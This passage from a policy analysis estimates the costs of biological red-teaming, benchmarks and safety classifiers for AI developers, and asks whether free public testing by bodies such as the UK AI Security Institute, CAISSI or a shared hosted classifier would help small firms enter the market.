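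The rules also give developers a reason to test, because a developer could be responsible for an illegal export if its released model gave controlled information to foreign users. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want the government to exempt good-faith testing without weakening that incentive. They wrote in December 2025, and the departments may have issued clearer guidance since.

### Entering the market without testing

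Any of these obstacles can lead a firm to stay out of the market, release its model late, or release it without proper tests. Staying out leaves customers with fewer suppliers, and a late release loses the firm sales. Skipping the tests saves the firm money but exposes other people to a risk that nobody has measured.

At present, the third result is the easiest to observe. Of the 375 biological AI tools surveyed, only 3% had any safeguards, and developers released the rest without them. Ho and Berg found no information on biological testing from four language-model developers already in the market. Neither count would include firms that never entered, so costs may have kept some out unnoticed. Still, a developer with no legal duty to test has little reason to abandon a profitable model because testing is expensive.

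Expense also doesn't explain all the missing tests. One of the four developers was xAI, which spent roughly a thousand times as much on training Grok 4 as a full red-teaming contract costs. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, xAI had disclosed by August 2025, two months after Ho and Berg's review, that its advanced model often exceeded human experts in biology. xAI could have afforded to test for this earlier. DeepSeek could also have run existing benchmarks for about 0.4% of the cost of V3's final training run, and may have done so without publishing the results.

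A legal duty to test would make skipping the tests much riskier. GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger, and European authorities had imposed more than €1.6 billion in fines by April 2022. Janßen and colleagues surveyed German developers and found that one in seven had removed an app because of GDPR's new requirements and costs, and one in 11 had finished an app but decided not to launch it. If lawmakers extended testing duties to cheap models, some developers that now skip the tests would probably withdraw their models or decide not to release them.

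## Would public provision change who enters?

Free tests and safeguards would probably bring in very few developers that train their own models, because most firms that can pay for the training can also pay for the tests. Free help could determine whether somebody releases a cheap fine-tuned model or an academic tool, but only where a law or a customer requires testing. Today's public testers mostly work with the largest laboratories, and none appears to offer a service that a small firm can book. A better argument for public provision is that more models would get tested, and by people the developer didn't choose.

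### Who gets a free test now

The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release. In February 2024, under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute (2024) said it couldn't evaluate every released model, so it chose models by estimated risk, based on factors such as how much computing power went into training and how accessible the model would be. These criteria make large developers' models more likely to be chosen, but the institute also considers openly released models, so a small developer's worrying open-weight model has some chance of being tested. The criteria may have changed since then.

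A developer that the institute selects gets feedback that isn't guaranteed to be accurate. The institute keeps its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. It doesn't declare any model safe, so the developer has no certificate to show customers. The developer also still has to pay its own staff to fix whatever the testers find.

The October 2026 Budget gave the institute an additional £120 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). That is nearly two years of its current spending, which American comparisons put at roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. But The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes the institute's job as testing the most powerful models, so the extra money may not reach smaller developers.

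The American testing centre, until recently called CAISI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's total at about $15 million because the centre also has a two-year loan. One bill in Congress would raise its funding to $20 million, and a draft of another would authorise $100 million.

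NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name, describes voluntary agreements with private developers and evaluations of risks including biosecurity. The description does not exclude small firms, but the five developers with agreements are Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre's public form, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, is for recruits, guest researchers and nonprofit partners, not developers who want a test.

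A company can also get a test without asking for one. CAISSI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, after its release in June 2026. But part of the centre's job is to study foreign competitors, so such tests aren't much of a service to small developers. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August. It covers hacking, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026), and the government hadn't released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

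The European Union pays evaluators to work for its regulator. The group led by FAR.AI also includes SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp, according to SecureBio, and it supplies tests to the European Commission rather than to developers. A mid-size firm covered by the Code of Practice still has to arrange its own assessment and usually hire an outside evaluator. The Commission's contract could make this harder by taking up the time of some of the few evaluators the firm might hire.

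Small developers benefit most from the work the Frontier Model Forum has helped fund. The Forum says the Virology Capabilities Test is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, so a small firm without a safety team may have to argue that it qualifies. Anyone can read the results of the Active Site trial, though an independent board reviewed the findings before publication and could have delayed their release.

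| Provider | Can a small developer ask for help? | What it would receive | What it would still pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Apparently not for a test, since the institute chooses | Confidential feedback | Fixing problems, safeguards |
| CAISSI | It could propose an agreement, but the known partners are all large | Feedback, possibly before release | Preparing access, fixing problems, safeguards |
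| EU AI Office's evaluators | No, they work for the Commission | Nothing directly | Its own assessment and outside evaluator |
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes, for a benchmark, if it has a safety team | Test questions and published trial results | Running the test and everything after a high score |

Anyone can use the UK institute's Inspect software for running tests, which is free under an open-source licence, according to UKAuthority. Academic groups can also seek grants. DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes a £5 million programme from March 2025 that offered up to £200,000 per project. That is about $268,000, enough to run many biological tools behind managed access for a year. But the programme funds research on AI security, so a group seeking money to keep a server running may not qualify.

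### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The UK's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million of public money, about $134 million, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026), which prints the pounds as euros. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more in credits and support. With this funding, the lab looks at first like a large new source of free testing.

The lab's initial aims are to detect emerging biological threats early and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures, according to the government's description, reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer. The government also wants the lab to study risks created by advances in AI, so it could test models later. For now, its stated plans don't include testing developers' models or supplying developers with safeguards.

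OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support, rather than money the lab can spend freely. According to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab can use the credits to run the companies' models. The credits would be of little use for hiring virologists to red-team another firm's model. They may also cost the companies less than their face value, since serving one more query usually costs a developer less than it charges.

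The lab could affect small developers indirectly. Basecamp Research, a London company that builds AI models for biology, will provide its models and expertise, and may learn about safeguards in return. The lab will also recruit people who understand both biology and AI. Over several years it might train more of them, but at first it will compete for specialists that small firms already struggle to hire.

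If the lab did start testing models, its funding would raise a question about its independence, because two large developers would be supplying up to two-thirds of its resources by face value while it judged their models or those of their competitors.

### Four developers with and without help

Suppose a government offered two services that don't exist today. One is a pool of cleared experts, biologists the government has vetted to handle dangerous information, who would red-team models for free. The other is a hosted classifier that runs on public servers and screens a developer's traffic. The table shows how they would affect the earlier estimates for a small company that runs its own service and whose model scores high on biology benchmarks.

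| Item | Cost without help | Cost with help |
|---|---|---|
| Running benchmarks | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Expert red-teaming | $75,000–650,000 | $25,000–150,000 |
| Building a classifier, or connecting to the hosted one | $100,000–900,000 | $17,000–50,000 |
| Computing for screening | $5,000–120,000 | $0 |
| Paying people to attack the safeguards | $35,000–175,000 | $35,000–175,000 |
| Reviewing accounts and vetting biologists | $40,000–470,000 | $40,000–470,000 |
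| Total | $275,000–$2.3 million | $137,000–865,000 |

Public help removes half to five-eighths of the total cost. The company no longer pays the experts' fees, but it still pays for management and security. Most of the remaining cost is for work that an outsider can't easily do, such as deciding which customers to trust. All these figures are estimates, including the assumed one to three months for one engineer to connect to the classifier.

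Whether that would change a decision to enter depends on the developer:

| Developer | Burden without help | Burden with help | Could it change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-size firm with $50 million in development costs | 0.6–4.7% of those costs | 0.3–1.7% | Rarely |
| Firm that trains a capable model for $12.5 million in total | 2.2–18.7% of those costs | 1.1–6.9% | Only near break-even |
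| Firm doing light fine-tuning for $22,000–160,000 of computing | $100,000 for basic tests | About $10,000 of staff time | Yes, if someone requires the tests |
| Academic group with a biological tool | $165,000–325,000 a year for managed access | $20,000–50,000 a year | Yes, if someone requires managed access |

The mid-size firm would welcome the saving, but a 15% change in the price of chips would affect its budget more than all its spending on biosecurity.

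The earlier example of 100 potential entrants gives a rough answer for the firm that trains cheaply. Without biosecurity costs, 75 entered, and a $1 million bill reduced that to 73. If public help halved the bill, the sales a firm needs to break even would fall from $27 million to $26 million, and 74 would enter. The government would pay for $0.5 million of work for each of the 74, or $37 million in total, to gain one entrant, because the other 73 would have entered anyway.

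A government would struggle to help only the firms near break-even, because it can't see their sales forecasts and every applicant would have a reason to seem to be one of them. A size limit like the FDA's waiver for small drug companies is easier to apply. It would exclude the richest firms but still pay for many small ones that didn't need the money.

Public provision could matter most for light fine-tuning, because $10,000 of staff time is much less likely to end a small project than a compulsory $100,000 package. A government could lower the cost further by testing popular open-weight models once and publishing the results. If 100 developers build on the same base model, a $0.5 million red-teaming contract comes to $5,000 per developer. Developers would still need to check that their own training hadn't added biological knowledge or removed refusals, which they can do fairly cheaply with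 benchmarks.

If national laboratories hosted academic tools, as Rivera suggests they could, the developers would avoid the cost of servers and most of the software work. They would still spend $20,000 to $50,000, assuming that keeping a tool up to date takes a tenth to a quarter of one engineer's time. But academic groups now release nearly all their tools without safeguards, so free hosting would not lead to many more tools unless funders or governments first began to require managed access.

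### The same money spent on computing

A government that only wants more competitors should compare free testing with free computing. At $2 an hour, $0.5 million buys 250,000 chip-hours, about 9% of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Giving each firm in the example that much computing would lower its costs as much as the free tests do, so the same 74 firms would enter.

Publicly provided computing would help new developers enter the market more than free testing would today, because every developer needs computing. A firm with no duty to test can skip the tests, in which case free testing saves it nothing. Taking a free test might even leave the firm worse off, since a bad result would be awkward to ignore.

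The balance changes if testing and safeguards become compulsory, because a public body can build some things once for everyone. Suppose it builds one classifier for $0.9 million and screens traffic for 50 small services, each with an annual inference bill of $500,000. It couldn't use Anthropic's cheapest design, because that requires access to the model's internal calculations. The design with a small classifier in front of a larger one would add about 6.6% to computing costs, or $33,000 per service, if the classifiers are about as large relative to the models as Anthropic's. The first-year total would be about $2.6 million.

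The 50 services would save between $4.4 million and $48.5 million after connection costs. Each public dollar would therefore remove about $2 to $19 of private cost, while a dollar of free computing removes about $1. The high figure assumes that every firm would otherwise have built an elaborate system, which is unlikely. Still, for firms that must have a classifier, a shared one is a better use of public money than free computing.

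Red-teaming offers no similar saving, since specialists have to examine each model separately. It is also hard to buy in large amounts because there are few suppliers. The £36 million that the UK government is spending to upgrade Cambridge University's DAWN supercomputer would pay for 96 red-teaming contracts at $0.5 million each, but the suppliers might need years to carry them out.

For academic groups, free computing would cover part of the cost of safeguards. Servers account for $44,000 to $175,000 of the annual cost of managed access, so a university supercomputer that could host tools for vetted users would remove much of that cost.

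A government could also require developers who receive free computing to run biology benchmarks. This would cost each recipient at most $20,000, which is little compared with the grant, and would produce results from developers who might otherwise never test.

### Which costs each kind of help removes

| Form of provision | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Free benchmarks | Writing the test, at $0.4 million or more | Staff time, and everything that follows a high score |
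| Shared wet-lab trial | Up to $1.9 million for a trial of one's own | A long wait, and doubt about whether the result applies |
| Pool of cleared experts | $50,000–500,000 in fees, and the search for specialists | Preparing access, fixing problems, waiting for a place |
| Hosted classifier | Most of the engineering and computing | Account reviews, vetting, lost customers |

Free benchmarks already exist, so more of them would save most small firms little. New ones would help most if they regularly replaced those on which models already score near the maximum.

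A shared trial saves the most money, but few small firms would have paid for their own. They benefit mainly from the published result, so a government might do better to pay for larger trials of the best models than to reserve places for small developers.

The pool of experts would help with the shortage of people as well as the cost. Firms wouldn't have to find and vet virologists themselves, and a government could arrange export licences once for the whole pool. But the pool wouldn't increase the number of experts. If it hires them from existing suppliers, a firm that would have paid for a test may have to wait for a free one instead.

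If a public body hosted the classifier, queries from developers' customers would pass through its servers, which a drug company with secret research might refuse to accept. One successful jailbreak could work against every service that used the classifier. The public body would also have to choose what to block for companies with very different customers. Publishing the classifier for developers to run themselves would solve the privacy problem, but attackers could then practise jailbreaks on their own copies.

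A hosted classifier can't protect open-weight models, so developers who publish weights would gain more from a carefully filtered set of training data. A public body could also make that dataset once and share it with developers it trusts.

### Reasons to provide tests even if nobody new enters

Free testing could be worth the money even if it brings in no new competitors, because more models would get tested. Untested models already on the market pose the same risk either way. Making tests free removes price as an excuse for skipping them, though it doesn't seem to be the only one.

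SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* proposes stronger incentives. The US government would require an independent biological evaluation of any model it buys or deploys, and developers would get some protection from lawsuits if they submitted their models to testing and dealt with the risks it found. Large firms could easily afford to qualify for that protection, but small firms might not be able to, so free or cheap tests would make the proposal fairer.

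Public testing would also make results easier to compare. If one company tries hard to get dangerous answers from its model and another barely tries, their scores aren't comparable even on the same benchmark. SecureBio wants evaluators to use the same tests and settings for every model. It already combines several benchmarks into a single Bio Capabilities Index, on which some newer models score below older ones because they refuse risky questions. A buyer who saw only the score might think a model lacked dangerous knowledge when it had only refused to answer, so a public tester would need to report refusals separately.

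Standard tests have supporters in industry too. Taylor (2026), who set up the American testing centre and now runs an AI company, calls for public, standardised testing tools in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*.

The third benefit is independence. According to SecureBio, companies often define the scope of outside tests themselves and don't have to act on the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) compares this with letting car makers judge their own crash tests. It proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by fees from companies that choose to join, that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Assigned auditors would have less reason to be lenient because they wouldn't depend on the developer for their next contract.

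The clearinghouse is also meant to help new auditing firms enter the market. That could help small developers more than a direct subsidy, because more auditors would mean shorter waits and probably lower prices. The benefit depends on how the fees work, since a flat fee would be another fixed cost, while a fee that rises with revenue would have large developers pay for part of small developers' testing.

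But government testers aren't automatically independent. Officials at CAISSI were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted by ABC News. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The UK institute depends on companies' cooperation for early access. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions make federal agencies less independent, which is partly why it wants private auditors to do the testing under government oversight.

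A trusted independent result might also help a small firm sell its model. Virginia is studying a voluntary scheme in which approved bodies would check models and give a seal to those that pass. Suppose a seal raised sales by 5% for the example firm with $26 million in expected revenue. At a 50% margin, the firm would earn an extra $650,000, more than the $500,000 it would save if public help halved its $1 million bill. A seal could be worth more to an unknown firm than to a large company that already has a reputation. There is no evidence yet that customers would take a biosecurity seal into account.

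### Queues, dependence and wasted money

Free services attract more applicants than they can serve. If a public body can red-team 20 models a year and 30 developers ask, ten will still be waiting after the first year, and the last of them will wait another six months. At the earlier estimate of the cost of delay, about two weeks of waiting would cancel the example firm's saving on a $0.5 million test. Testing the riskiest models first would make sense for safety, but it would often put small firms at the back of the queue.

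Charging for faster service would help firms that can't wait. It would be simpler to reserve the experts for models that have already scored high on a benchmark. Developers would lose nothing if their models are clearly weak, and the queue would be shorter.

Free help may also discourage firms from learning to do the work. Somebody at the company has to understand a red team's findings, decide what the model should refuse, and respond when a customer behaves strangely. A firm that leaves all of this to a public body may not notice when its next update makes the model more dangerous. Many small firms have no biologist, so the help wouldn't replace existing skills, but a firm close to hiring its first biologist might decide not to. Providers could require each developer to name an employee who works alongside the testers.

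Public provision could also hurt private suppliers. Few firms would pay Signature Science or SecureBio for a test that a government offers for free, and a supplier with less work has less reason to train new specialists. A government could avoid this by paying existing suppliers to test small firms' models, though it would have to accept their prices.

The most predictable waste is paying for firms that would have bought the tests themselves. A rich developer doesn't need free red-teaming, and even among the small firms in the example, nearly all would have entered without it. This is a serious objection if the purpose is to increase entry, but a weaker one if the purpose is safety, because the public still gets an independent result about a model that people will use. Even then, a government could charge large developers full price and spend the money on models that nobody would otherwise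 test.
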